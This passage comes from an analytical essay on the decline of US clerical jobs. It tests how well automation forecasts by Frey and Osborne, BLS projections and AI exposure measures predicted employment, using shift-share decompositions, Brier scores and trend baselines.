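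The French figures also differ from the American ones on age. The shortfall was 14 per cent for jobs requiring less than a year's experience and 16 per cent for those requiring more than four years, and the differences between experience levels were not statistically significant. Both results can be right, because vacancies measure hiring and payrolls measure jobs. If a firm does not replace a 50-year-old bookkeeper who leaves, it posts one vacancy fewer, but the bookkeepers who stay keep their jobs.

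Vacancies can fall when workers stop changing employers, even if firms need as many staff as before. The Coface study removes part of this problem by comparing occupations within industries, but exposed and less exposed occupations may still differ in how often people leave. The study says that its results do not isolate the effect of AI. Goldman Sachs economists reported a similar pattern in the United States in May 2026. According to the Daily Herald, they found that openings had fallen below pre-pandemic levels in occupations where AI could substitute for workers, and had fallen more gradually elsewhere.

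In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic published a measure based on what people already use AI for. It starts from Eloundou and colleagues' labels and adds data on how much people use Anthropic's model Claude for each task. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the measure includes only work-related use and gives more weight to uses where Claude does the task than to those where it assists. It covers both conversations with Claude and requests sent by companies' own software. Cottrill Research's *New Measures for Examining AI's Impact on Labor Markets* lists data-entry keyers and customer service representatives among the ten most exposed occupations.

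This measure fits the long decline of data-entry work better than a list headed by mathematicians does. But it records tasks without showing who did them, so a sales manager who asks Claude to put figures into a table raises the measured exposure of data-entry keyers without employing any. Massenkoff and McCrory also found that occupations with more observed use have weaker BLS projections, whereas Eloundou and colleagues' scores alone do not predict the projections. BLS's past projections for clerks have been too optimistic, so the measure's agreement with BLS projections is weak evidence that it will predict employment.

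### Has the decline sped up?

The next table compares the yearly change in employment before and after about 2021 for the three occupations with the clearest figures. The figures for secretaries and customer service come from the National Employment Matrix, and those for keyers come from the employer survey.

| Occupation | Earlier change per year | Later change per year |
|---|---|---|
| General secretaries | −0.8% (2012 to about 2019) | −2.4% (about 2019 to 2024); −2.8% (2024–25) |
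| Data-entry keyers | −3.5% (2011–21) | −3.6% (2021–25) |
| Customer service representatives | +0.9% (2014–24) | −5.3% (2024–25) |

The number of general secretaries has been falling faster than in the 2010s, but most of the acceleration came before the latest year. The period from 2019 to 2024 includes the pandemic, a change of occupational codes and three years without ChatGPT. The 2019 count is rounded, and within its margin of error the number could have fallen by anywhere from 2.0 to 2.9 per cent a year between 2019 and 2024. The latest year's fall of 2.8 per cent is within that range, and the employer survey shows a fall of only 1.8 per cent for nearly the same year. The rate of decline for data-entry keyers has not changed.

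Of the three occupations, only customer service representatives had a clear change in their employment trend. Their employment grew slowly for a decade, then fell by one job in twenty in a year. The employer survey and the matrix show nearly the same fall. These workers answer questions by telephone and in writing, which chatbots can now do. Offshoring or weaker demand could also explain the fall, and one year of data is not enough to separate these causes.

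The employer survey is slow to show recent changes because it pools three years of answers. The May 2025 estimate drops the November 2021 and May 2022 batches used in the May 2024 estimate and adds those of November 2024 and May 2025. The one-year change in an occupation's share of jobs is therefore roughly a third of the change over three years. The 1.8 per cent fall for general secretaries is close to their average yearly decline between early 2022 and early 2025, and it would barely reflect a sudden drop in the last few months of that period.

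The survey answers behind the May 2025 estimates date, on average, from about February 2024, so the estimates mostly describe offices where AI was a chatbot. They don't measure how clerical employment has responded to the systems of 2025 and 2026, which can operate office software. An unchanged pace of decline also doesn't prove that AI had no effect, because nobody knows how fast the decline would have been without it. The number of full-time data-entry keyers had been falling more slowly since 2013 than in the decade before, and AI could have sustained a decline that was otherwise slowing. The May 2026 estimates will be the first based entirely on answers given after ChatGPT's release.

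## What besides automation moved clerical employment?

Growth in healthcare, outsourcing, changes in job duties and employers' decisions about whom to replace all affected the number of clerical jobs. But according to the best causal evidence, office software caused much of the decline. The programs that appear most often in that evidence are Word and Excel, which offices had long before 2013. A forecaster who expected machine learning to shrink clerical work could therefore have predicted the number of jobs correctly but for the wrong reason.

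### Splitting the change in two

An occupation can lose jobs because the industries that employ it shrink, or because those industries use fewer of its workers than before. Economists separate the two with a shift-share decomposition:

$$\Delta E_o = \sum_i \bar{s}_{o,i}\,\Delta E_i + \sum_i \bar{E}_i\,\Delta s_{o,i}$$

Here $E_i$ is the number of jobs in industry $i$, $s_{o,i}$ is occupation $o$'s share of those jobs, $\Delta$ is the change between two dates, and a bar marks the average of the values at those dates. The first sum is the part due to industry growth, and the second is the part due to changing shares. Using averages makes the two parts add up exactly to the total change.

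BLS publishes the figures needed for this calculation for the main employers of each occupation. In May 2016, BLS counted 161,590 legal secretaries in legal services, or 14.39 per cent of the industry's jobs, which implies a total of about 1.12 million jobs. In May 2023, it counted 124,060, or 10.45 per cent of about 1.19 million jobs. The table gives the results for legal secretaries and for medical secretaries in physicians' offices. The row for general secretaries uses the National Employment Matrix and treats the whole economy as a single industry.

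| Occupation | Period | Due to industry growth | Due to changing share | Total change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal secretaries in legal services | 2016–23 | +8,000 | −45,500 | −37,500 |
| Medical secretaries in physicians' offices | 2020–23 | +19,800 | +35,600 | +55,400 |
| General secretaries, all industries | 2012–25 | +337,000 | −772,000 | −435,000 |

The number of legal secretaries fell by 13 per cent between May 2011 and May 2016, even though their industry was growing. *Legal Secretary*, a mid-2010s post by the labour-market data company Lightcast, described the occupation as doing about as well as legal services as a whole and estimated a 0.5 per cent gain for 2013–14.

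The growth of healthcare, which BLS and most commentators credit for the growth in medical secretaries, explains only about a third of their increase in physicians' offices between 2020 and 2023. The rest came from an increase in their share of jobs in those offices, from 7.20 to 8.51 per cent.

The usual explanation, growth in the industry, fits better over a longer period. Medical secretaries' jobs grew by 33 per cent between 2012 and 2022. Jobs in ambulatory care, which includes physicians' and dentists' offices and outpatient clinics, grew by 31 per cent between 2013 and 2023, according to Altarum's *Health Care Employment Growth is Projected to Moderate*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* puts about 60 per cent of medical secretaries in ambulatory care and another 23 per cent in general hospitals. The industry's growth therefore roughly accounts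 for the growth in medical secretaries' jobs over the decade to 2022, and the growth beyond that came late.

That extra growth could come from more billing and insurance paperwork for each doctor, from reclassified receptionists, or from the new estimation method of 2021, which falls in the same period. Any of these would affect the share column, so it is the less reliable half of the calculation.

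Legal secretaries' share of legal services jobs can also fall for reasons other than automation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), some law firms were giving paralegals administrative work that legal secretaries used to do. If paralegals' share of these jobs rose as fast as BLS projected in 2013, it increased by about 1.5 percentage points in seven years. If every additional paralegal replaced a legal secretary, that would explain about two-fifths of the 3.9-point fall in the secretaries' share.

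### Typing that moved to the manager's desk

For most of the twentieth century, senior staff did not operate office machinery. A manager spoke to a secretary, who worked the typewriter and the files. Manthorpe calls this an interface problem in *The case of the disappearing secretary*. New machines therefore created clerical jobs. As forklightning points out in *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, a typewriter needs an operator. Firms also kept more records as records became cheaper.

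Personal computers changed that arrangement because managers could use them directly. Between 1984 and 1989, the share of secretaries who used a computer at work rose from 46 to 77 per cent. Office and administrative support grew from less than 12 per cent of US employment in 1950 to nearly 17 per cent in 1980, and has declined since.

Much clerical work moved to other employees and to customers. When a manager types her own letters, that time counts as part of a management job. Most professionals now claim their own travel expenses, and customers book online instead of telephoning. This matters for judging the forecasts because Frey and Osborne asked whether a machine could do all of an occupation's tasks. No machine of the 1990s could write a letter unaided, yet typists lost their jobs because software had made typing easy enough for everybody else.

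### What office software did to clerical hiring

Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, measured the effect of this ordinary software. They took more than eight million online advertisements for office and administrative jobs, from 2007 and 2010–16, and counted how many of 821 named technologies each mentioned. To see what changed within a job, they compared advertisements for the same job title at the same firm in the same area.

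Employers who asked for more software skills also asked for more education and experience. Each additional program listed in an advertisement was associated with a 1.6 percentage point higher chance of an educational requirement and about 0.12 more years of required experience. Among firms that had not mentioned software in 2007 or 2010, demand for education jumped in the year they first mentioned it and stayed higher afterwards.

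The advertisements kept listing typing, filing and record-keeping, and added legal, accounting, personnel and research work. Dillender and Forsythe interpret this as a broadening of the job, which is probably right, but an advertisement does not show how long each task takes. Online advertisements have unlimited room, so an employer can keep listing typing even when it has come to take only ten minutes a day.

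Advertisements also cannot show whether jobs disappeared, so Dillender and Forsythe turned to census data on commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which people travel to work. Comparing zones directly would mislead, because firms in prosperous places may both buy more software and hire more people. They therefore predicted each zone's software use from facts that local conditions after 2007 could not have influenced:

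$$Z_{g,t} = \sum_o \sum_i \frac{L_{i,g}}{L_g} \times \frac{L_{i,o}}{L_i} \times T_{o,t}$$

Here $L_{i,g}/L_g$ is industry $i$'s share of the jobs in zone $g$ in 2000, $L_{i,o}/L_i$ is occupation $o$'s share of that industry's jobs nationwide in 2000, and $T_{o,t}$ is the average number of software programs mentioned in job advertisements for the occupation in the rest of the country in year $t$. A zone with many insurers in 2000 gets a high prediction because insurers employ many clerks, and clerks across the country were starting to use new software in their jobs.

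The next table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more software, measured by the spread between zones in 2007.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Office jobs as a share of employment (average 13%) | −0.9 to −1.1 points |
| Graduates as a share of office workers (average 15%) | +2.5 to +2.8 points |
| Pay of office workers with a degree | +3.4% to +3.8% |
| Pay of office workers without a degree | −1.8%, not distinguishable from zero |
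| Employment rate, all working-age people | more than +1 point |

Software cut office jobs by about 7 per cent, while total employment rose, with the gains going to women with degrees. Pay outside office work fell by about 1 per cent for graduates and 4 per cent for people without degrees, perhaps because people who would once have become clerks were competing for other jobs.

This is good evidence that software caused part of the decline, but how much is less certain. In the raw data, the office share fell only 0.3 points more in zones where software use grew one standard deviation more. That is less than a third of the main estimate, which assumes the prediction is unrelated to anything else that cut clerical jobs. But banks and insurers may also have been quicker to send back-office work elsewhere, in which case the method would attribute those losses to software. Using the industry mix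 of 1970 instead of 2000 gave nearly the same estimate, which weakens some objections but not the one about back-office work.

Dillender and Forsythe expected the office share of employment to stabilise as the remaining jobs became less routine. It has gone on falling instead.

### Why bookkeepers and stock clerks went opposite ways

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that when software takes over a clerk's routine tasks, the effect on pay depends on which tasks are left. The invented ledger clerks from earlier spend most of their time copying invoices and the rest working out why some do not add up. If software does the copying, only the harder work remains and fewer people can do it, so pay rises and employment falls. If software resolves the discrepancies instead, almost anyone can do the copying that remains, so more people enter the job and pay falls.

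The argument holds only if tasks are bundled, meaning that each worker must be able to do every task in the occupation that machines do not do. The hardest remaining task then determines who can enter the occupation.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018:

1. They scored how expert each task is from the wording of its description. Words that are rare in ordinary English and belong to a particular field, such as engineering, raise the score.
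2. They compared the government's task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018, using a language-processing method that recognises the same task in different words, and sorted tasks into removed, retained and added.
3. They related the resulting change in expertise to changes in each occupation's pay and employment.

Occupations that lost their easier tasks tended to gain pay and lose workers, while those that lost their expert tasks tended to lose pay and gain workers. Losing tasks also reduced employment, separately from the effect of which tasks were lost. Autor and Thompson's two example occupations are both clerical.

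| | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Workers, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change in workers | −32% | +175% |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change in pay | +39% | −13% |

Computers automated routine work for both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, leaving accounting clerks mostly with problem-solving and inventory clerks mostly with counting, stocking and weighing. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes accounting clerk jobs as having become more selective, and inventory clerk jobs as having become easier to enter but lower-paid.

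Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote another explanation for the decline in bookkeepers. Firms may need a fixed amount of bookkeeping, so they employ fewer clerks as each becomes more productive, however many people are qualified. Autor and Thompson's model excludes this by assuming that demand responds strongly to price. I would not expect that assumption to hold for routine accounts, since a firm doesn't need more bookkeeping just because the price falls. The growth of warehousing must also account for some of the increase in inventory clerks. The pattern across 303 occupations is harder to explain in these ways than either example.

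Exposure scores can mislead forecasters because they cover the tasks that software can do and not the difficulty of the rest. Two clerical jobs with similar scores can therefore move in opposite directions. The model also allows an occupation to change direction. Automation raises its pay as long as it keeps some expert tasks. Once machines can do the last of them, anyone can enter, so pay drops and employment rises for a time before slowly contracting. If AI could also resolve the discrepancies, what happens to bookkeepers could look more like what happened to inventory clerks.

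### Jobs that changed their name or country

Secretaries whose duties broaden in the way Dillender and Forsythe describe may become office managers, coordinators or paralegals. Some of them are then no longer counted as secretaries even though they haven't changed jobs, but nobody has measured how many. Retitling within the office occupations doesn't change the group's total employment, so it cannot explain why the group's share of employment fell by 14 per cent between 2014 and 2024.

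Dillender and Forsythe found that the jobs growing outside office work went to women with degrees. These may have been new jobs for displaced or would-be secretaries, or the best-qualified secretaries may have received new titles that moved them out of the office-work category. Dillender and Forsythe's census data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Administrative assistants became more likely to have a degree between 1980 and 2015. In the New York metropolitan area, the share with one rose from 9.5 to 31.5 per cent, according to *Technology Adoption and the Changing Role and Background of Clerical Workers* (2025), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, part of the US central bank. Outside metropolitan areas, the share rose from 6 to 17.5 per cent.

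Outsourcing within the country moves clerks from one industry to another, lowering the occupation's share of employment in the first and raising it in the second, without necessarily changing the national total. Outsourcing through staffing agencies looks unimportant for legal secretaries. In 2016, the employment services industry had only 1,710 of the country's 191,200 legal secretaries, while law firms and other legal services had 85 per cent.

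Offshoring lowers the national total of clerical jobs. The Associated Press describes Stephanie Martinez, who works from El Salvador as executive assistant to the head of a US software company, through an agency that places Latin American assistants mainly with US technology firms. US employment surveys do not count her. If an American held the job before her, the surveys recorded the loss of a secretarial job that had not been automated. Martinez also manages most of the company's invoices and billing, which is partly a bookkeeper's work, so her occupation would be hard to classify even if the surveys included her. Her case shows how offshoring can reduce the count, but not how often it does, and the occupational surveys do not measure that.

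### Why job losses lag behind the software

Offices adopt software at different speeds partly because labour costs differ. The Cleveland Fed commentary compares two firms that need an accounting assistant, one in New York and one in Billings, Montana. Software that could do the work costs both firms the same, but the New York firm has to pay a much higher wage, so it has more reason to buy the software.

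Between 1980 and 2015, the share of workers in clerical or sales jobs fell by 6.5 percentage points in the most expensive third of metropolitan areas and by 2.3 points in the cheapest third. Firms in expensive areas also spent more on information technology per clerical worker. Some firms may have moved their back offices to cheaper cities instead of automating the work, which would produce a similar gap in job shares but would not explain the higher spending on technology.

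The same program was on sale in both places, so the two assistants would have had the same technical rating. As software gets cheaper, the incentive to use it spreads to places like Billings. Its quality-adjusted price fell by 54 per cent between December 2007 and August 2024. The commentary concludes that clerks in smaller and cheaper areas, who still do more of the traditional routine work, are now at greater risk.

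Employers can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives BLS's projection of 19,600 openings a year for legal secretaries, an occupation that has 156,300 jobs and that BLS expects to shrink. Nearly all of these openings, which equal about an eighth of the jobs each year, come from people who retire or change occupation. The number of legal secretaries fell by about 4 per cent a year between 2016 and 2019. Law firms could have made that reduction without dismissing anyone, by not replacing one in three of the people who left.

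Retirement limits how fast clerical jobs can disappear without layoffs, but it does not eliminate them, because an employer who still needs a secretary will hire one. In *The Invisible Disruption*, Kinder describes a 65-year-old office worker whose firm has begun to replace its clients' telephone lines with chat windows. Kinder expects her to retire before the change affects her job. If the job is then lost, it will appear in the statistics as a position left unfilled.

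Bookkeeping jobs are also lost more slowly because a firm remains responsible for its accounts and tax returns whatever software prepares them. Somebody has to check the entries and answer the auditor's questions. This gives a firm good reason to keep one bookkeeper but little reason to keep five, so it probably protects jobs best in small firms that have only one.

The pandemic could have sped this up by forcing firms to work without paper or a front desk. General secretaries lost jobs faster after 2019 than before, but legal secretaries' share of legal services jobs fell more slowly. It went from 14.39 per cent in May 2016 to 12.21 in May 2019, or 0.7 points a year, and then to 10.45 in May 2023, or 0.4 points a year. BLS changed how it assigns occupations in late 2017, which may have exaggerated the earlier fall. Still, the fall began before the pandemic, and there is no sign in these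 figures that the pandemic sped it up.

### Is this just automation arriving slowly?

A defender of the forecasts could argue that most of these causes are themselves results of automation. Managers took over typing because software made it easy, and an assistant in El Salvador can manage an American executive's diary because the diary is online. Retirements only determine when a firm cuts jobs that automation has already made unnecessary. On this view, the 2013 forecasts identified the right cause but expected its effects too soon.

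I think this account of the cause is mostly right. Emily Rolen, the lead economist in BLS's projections division, told the Associated Press that the story of office work over several rounds of projections had been one of "productivity-enhancing technologies, limiting demand for employment". Dillender and Forsythe's estimates also support it, as does the contrast between expensive and cheap cities.

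The decline in clerical employment up to 2016 gives the forecasts limited support, because word processors and spreadsheets explain it well, whereas Frey and Osborne argued for a new measure on the grounds that machine learning would reach work that ordinary programming could not. The office share of employment had been falling since 1980, so extending that trend already allowed for gradual automation. Automation alone also doesn't easily explain the growth in medical secretaries. Their appointments, bills and charts are not obviously harder to computerise than a law firm's letters, but their numbers grew with demand for care.

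The stronger claim needs evidence that clerical jobs fell faster at firms that adopted AI, and there is a little. The Cleveland Fed commentary cites a study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues of 321 French firms that adopted AI in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT. Clerical employment at those firms suffered, but other jobs did not, and total employment rose.

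## Which forecasting methods were calibrated?

None of the methods was well calibrated for clerical jobs, and most of them cannot be tested for calibration. BLS gave numbers and dates, but all seven clerical occupations compared here did worse between 2012 and 2022 than it had projected. Extending the previous decade's trend would have given smaller errors overall, though how much smaller depends on choices that a forecaster in 2013 would have had to make without knowing the outcome.

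### One set of occupations for every method

The common set is seven occupations for which Richards and Terkanian gave a 2012 count and a projection for 2022: general office clerks, bookkeeping clerks, data-entry keyers, typists, and general, executive and medical secretaries. As in the earlier comparison with BLS's projections, the 2022 outcomes are a published count for medical secretaries and estimates for the rest. The set includes legal secretaries only for Frey and Osborne. The number of legal secretary jobs fell by nearly a quarter in ten years, according to a rough estimate that combines the employer survey with the National Employment Matrix.

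In the table, a size in millions is the sum of a method's absolute errors. General and executive secretaries are combined because of the reclassification around 2010–12. Ranking is Spearman's correlation between the forecast and actual order.

| Method | Direction | Size | Ranking | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 7 of 8, if a high score means decline | Cannot be scored | −0.1 | Cannot be scored ("perhaps a decade or two") |
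| Task-based scores | Cannot be scored (clerks near the middle) | Cannot be scored | 0.8, on four broad groups in 21 countries | Cannot be scored |
| BLS, 2012–22 | 4 of 7 | 1.92 million jobs | 0.8 | Missed declines already under way |
| BLS, 2014–24 | 4 of 4 | Within 4% for two occupations, 25% and 46% out for two | 0.8, on four occupations | Declines came faster than projected |
| World Economic Forum, 2016 | Right for office work as a whole | −4.9% in five years, against a US pace of −1.3% | Cannot be scored | Pandemic distorts the target year |
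| McKinsey, 2017 | Right for office work | Cannot be scored (range of 0.3% to 28% for all work) | Cannot be scored | Open until 2030 |
| Constant-share baseline | 1 of 7 | 2.31 million jobs | Cannot be scored (same growth for all) | No decline forecast |
| Trend baseline, 2002–12 | 6 of 7 | 0.85 million jobs | 0.9 | Declines continued, as forecast |

BLS's 2012–22 projections ranked the occupations in nearly the right order but got the sizes of the changes badly wrong. Frey and Osborne were right that clerical work would shrink, but their probabilities did not predict which clerical occupations would shrink most.

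BLS ranked the occupations well, but the trend baseline, which involves no analysts, ranked them slightly better. The top and bottom of the list were easy to predict because typists and keyers had been declining in number for a decade while medical secretaries had been increasing.

BLS projections beat the constant-share baseline by less across the whole economy than for office work, where the long decline makes the baseline easy to beat. For 2012–22, BLS reports a total error of 17.1 percentage points over all detailed occupations, against 17.8 for the baseline. Its projections were better than the baseline for 432 occupations and worse for 316. For 2014–24, it reports 19.6 against 21.1 for the baseline. The BLS error was 4 per cent smaller than the baseline's in the first period and 7 per cent smaller in the second, compared with 28 and 30 per cent for office work as a group.

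### Probabilities of what, and by when?

Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 0.98 probability of automation, but they specified neither an event that a count of jobs could confirm nor a date by which it should happen. Their forecast therefore can't be checked in the way that a forecast of a 90 per cent chance of rain tomorrow can. Epoch AI concludes that no existing method can answer "When will AI improve productivity by X% on task T?", its example of a question that a useful method would answer.

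Frey and Osborne's probabilities do not specify what event they predict, and how well they perform depends on the event they are tested against. Frank and colleagues tried three: workers claiming unemployment benefit, workers leaving or losing their jobs, and changes in the skills that occupations require. The probabilities barely explained unemployment risk, but skill requirements tended to change more in occupations with higher probabilities. This is some evidence for reading 0.98 as "this job will change", but almost none for reading it as "these workers will end up on benefits".

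A forecast that gives a probability of automation but no date cannot be tested. If bookkeepers are still at work in 2033, a defender can say that the software has not yet had time to replace them. Surveys of AI researchers do include dates, but they help little here. In the survey by Stein-Perlman and colleagues (2022), which Epoch AI describes, 738 researchers estimated when machines could do every task of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. None of these jobs is clerical, and the estimates concern technical feasibility, which employment figures cannot settle. An earlier survey, by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, asked conference attendees in 2018 what share of tasks would be automatable in ten years. It did not define "automatable", and the answers ranged from 10 to 100 per cent.

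Calibration does not apply to exposure scores at all, because an exposure of 50 per cent is a share of tasks, not a probability. Only their ranking of occupations can be tested.

### Giving the probabilities an event

Frey and Osborne did not define the event their probabilities refer to, so testing their calibration requires choosing one. The event used here is a fall in employment of at least 10 per cent from 2012 to 2022. A fall that large is not survey noise, and ten years is the short end of their "decade or two". This definition was chosen with the outcomes already known, so it needs checking against other definitions.

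The Brier score is a standard measure of how good a set of probabilities was:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o}(p_o - y_o)^2$$

Here $p_o$ is the probability given to occupation $o$, and $y_o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Occupation | Probability | Change, 2012–22 | Event? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
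| Data-entry keyers | 0.99 | −33% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Legal secretaries | 0.98 | about −23% | Yes | 0.0004 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 0.98 | −12% | Yes | 0.0004 |
| General secretaries | 0.96 | −15% | Yes | 0.0016 |
| General office clerks | 0.96 | −10.04% | Yes, barely | 0.0016 |
| Executive secretaries | 0.86 | −37% | Yes | 0.0196 |
| Medical secretaries | 0.81 | +33% | No | 0.6561 |
| Typists | 0.81 | −52% | Yes | 0.0361 |

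The squared errors for the eight occupations add up to 0.716, which gives a Brier score of 0.09. The probabilities also look well calibrated. Among the five occupations scored at 0.96 or above, the expected number of events was 4.9 and five occurred. Among the other three, the expected number was 2.5 and two occurred.

Most of that success comes from predicting that clerical jobs in general would shrink. Giving every occupation the average probability, 0.92, would have scored 0.11. Medical secretaries account for more than nine-tenths of the error. The estimated number of general office clerks passed the threshold by roughly a thousand jobs out of 2.7 million. If it had just missed, the score would have been 0.20.

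The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and for 2033, the upper end of the forecast's "decade or two". The 2033 column assumes that each occupation keeps changing at its recent pace.

| Event: employment down by at least | Brier score, 2012–22 | Brier score, 2012–33 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.56 |

With a threshold of 20 per cent, the same probabilities go from good to much worse than a coin toss, because employment of bookkeepers, general secretaries and office clerks had not fallen that far by 2022. Moving the end date to 2033 helps only partly. At the recent pace, employment of general office clerks would be down 19.9 per cent by then, just short of the threshold, and the score would be 0.20. If it reached the threshold, the score would be 0.09. If employment instead follows the projections that the Bureau of Labor Statistics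 published in 2026, bookkeepers would miss the threshold too, and the score would be 0.32. The probabilities do worst in the 50 per cent row, which is closest to what many newspaper readers took the study to mean.

Limiting the test to clerks also makes the scores look better. Frey and Osborne gave insurance underwriters 0.99 and personal care aides 0.74, and both occupations grew. Adding those two to the eight would raise the Brier score for the 10 per cent event to 0.22. They are hand-picked exceptions, but high-risk jobs as a whole grew over the five years that Coelli and Borland studied, so the forecasts would very probably score badly in a test on all 702 occupations.

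### Does extending the old trend beat BLS?

For projections, the test is size. A trend baseline for 2022 needs counts from the decade before 2013, and Hecker (2004), in *Occupational employment projections to 2012*, gives BLS's figures for 2002: 1,983,000 bookkeeping clerks, 1,975,000 general secretaries and 1,526,000 executive secretaries. The simplest trend assumes that the next ten years bring the same change in jobs as the last ten:

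$$\hat{E}_{2022} = E_{2012} + (E_{2012} - E_{2002})$$

For bookkeeping clerks, the calculation is 1,799.8 + (1,799.8 − 1,983) = 1,616.6 thousand. The constant-share baseline increases the 2012 count by 10.75 per cent, BLS's projected growth in total employment, which gives 1,799.8 × 1.1075 = 1,993.3 thousand.

| Forecast for 2022 (thousands of jobs) | Bookkeeping clerks | General secretaries | General and executive secretaries |
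|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | 2,005 (+26%) | 2,632 (+33%) | 3,496 (+38%) |
| Constant-share baseline | 1,993 (+25%) | 2,574 (+30%) | 3,542 (+40%) |
| Trend baseline | 1,617 (+2%) | 2,674 (+35%) | 2,896 (+14%) |
| Approximate outcome | 1,590 | 1,980 | 2,530 |

The trend forecast was the most accurate for bookkeepers by a wide margin. This does not depend on the estimated count for 2022, because the same trend line extended to 2025 gives 1,562,000 jobs, and BLS counted 1,532,400.

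For general secretaries alone, the trend forecast is the worst of the three. Their number rose between 2002 and 2012, probably because of the reclassification, and the trend line extends that rise. Adding executive secretaries removes most of this distortion, and the trend's error is then less than half of BLS's. But a forecaster who applied the trend to the published category without knowing about the reclassification would have done worse than BLS.

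Simply repeating the 2012 counts would have worked better than the analysts' adjustments, roughly halving BLS's error for both bookkeepers and general secretaries.

Across the whole set, with the two kinds of secretary combined, the straight-line trend's errors total 0.85 million jobs and BLS's total 1.92 million. BLS did better on data-entry keyers, where its forecast was about 18,000 jobs too high and the trend's was about 100,000 too low. The trend falls below zero for typists by 2022, so the total counts it as a forecast of no jobs. A constant percentage decline avoids negative forecasts and gives nearly the same total error, 0.87 million.

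That margin was partly luck. Total employment was almost the same in 2012 as in 2002, because the recession wiped out most of the decade's growth, and the trend in clerical jobs carries that stagnation forward. Employment then grew by 13 per cent, which would have made the trend too pessimistic if clerks' share of employment had not begun to fall faster.

Extrapolating each occupation's share of all jobs, instead of its number of jobs, removes the effect of the recession. Bookkeepers held 1.38 per cent of jobs in 2002 and 1.24 per cent in 2012, so the trend gives 1.10 per cent in 2022. With BLS's projected total, that is 1.77 million jobs, 11 per cent too many. For general and executive secretaries together, the error is 25 per cent. Over the whole set of occupations, the share trend misses by 1.64 million jobs, an error about 15 per cent smaller than BLS's.

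So the plain trend does win for 2012–22, by a wide margin in numbers of jobs and a modest one in shares.

### How far to trust the comparison

The outcomes for the eight clerical occupations were correlated, because personal computers, online forms and shared calendars reached all of them, and so did the same recession and recovery. If one large clerical occupation had shrunk, the others probably had too, so seven correct forecasts may be little more evidence than two or three independent ones. A method with a general bias towards predicting job losses would do well on this set even if it used no information about clerical work.

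The ten-year window includes the pandemic. Total employment had recovered by 2022, but the pandemic may still have sped up the loss of secretarial jobs. Before 2019, general secretaries were losing only about 0.8 per cent of their jobs a year. At that pace, their employment would have fallen 8 per cent in ten years, short of the 10 per cent threshold. If the pandemic caused the faster decline, Frey and Osborne's score improved for a reason unrelated to machine learning.

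BLS could learn from its earlier editions when it prepared later ones, so comparing editions is unfair to the older ones. An analyst who checked the record in 2013, though, would have found little reason to expect a steeper decline. Hecker had projected 2.04 million bookkeepers for 2012, about 240,000 too many, but the recession explains that error. Bookkeepers' projected and actual shares of all jobs were both 1.24 per cent.

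BLS also did not become steadily more pessimistic afterwards. BLS's *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2022–32* projected that office jobs would fall by 6.2 per cent, from 19.9 million to 18.7 million. By 2024 they had fallen to 19.3 million, so about half of the decade's projected loss had come in two years. The 2024–34 edition nevertheless projected a smaller fall, of 3.9 per cent.

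The greatest risk is choosing the baseline after seeing the result. The forecast depends on the trend's starting year, because the number of bookkeepers rose from 1.98 million in 2002 to 2.11 million in 2006 before it fell. Extending the trend from 2006 to 2012 gives 1.28 million in 2022, which is 20 per cent too low, an error not much smaller than BLS's overestimate. For industries, BLS fits the trend to the previous ten years. Applying that rule here gives a starting year of 2002 and offers some protection against picking a convenient one.

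For the 2014–24 edition, whether BLS's projection for bookkeepers was more accurate than a trend line depends on the line's starting year. The projection was 4 per cent too high. A line from 2002 through the 2014 count would have been 2 per cent too high, and a line from 2006 would have been 15 per cent too low. In 2014, many forecasters would have thought the more recent starting year more sensible.
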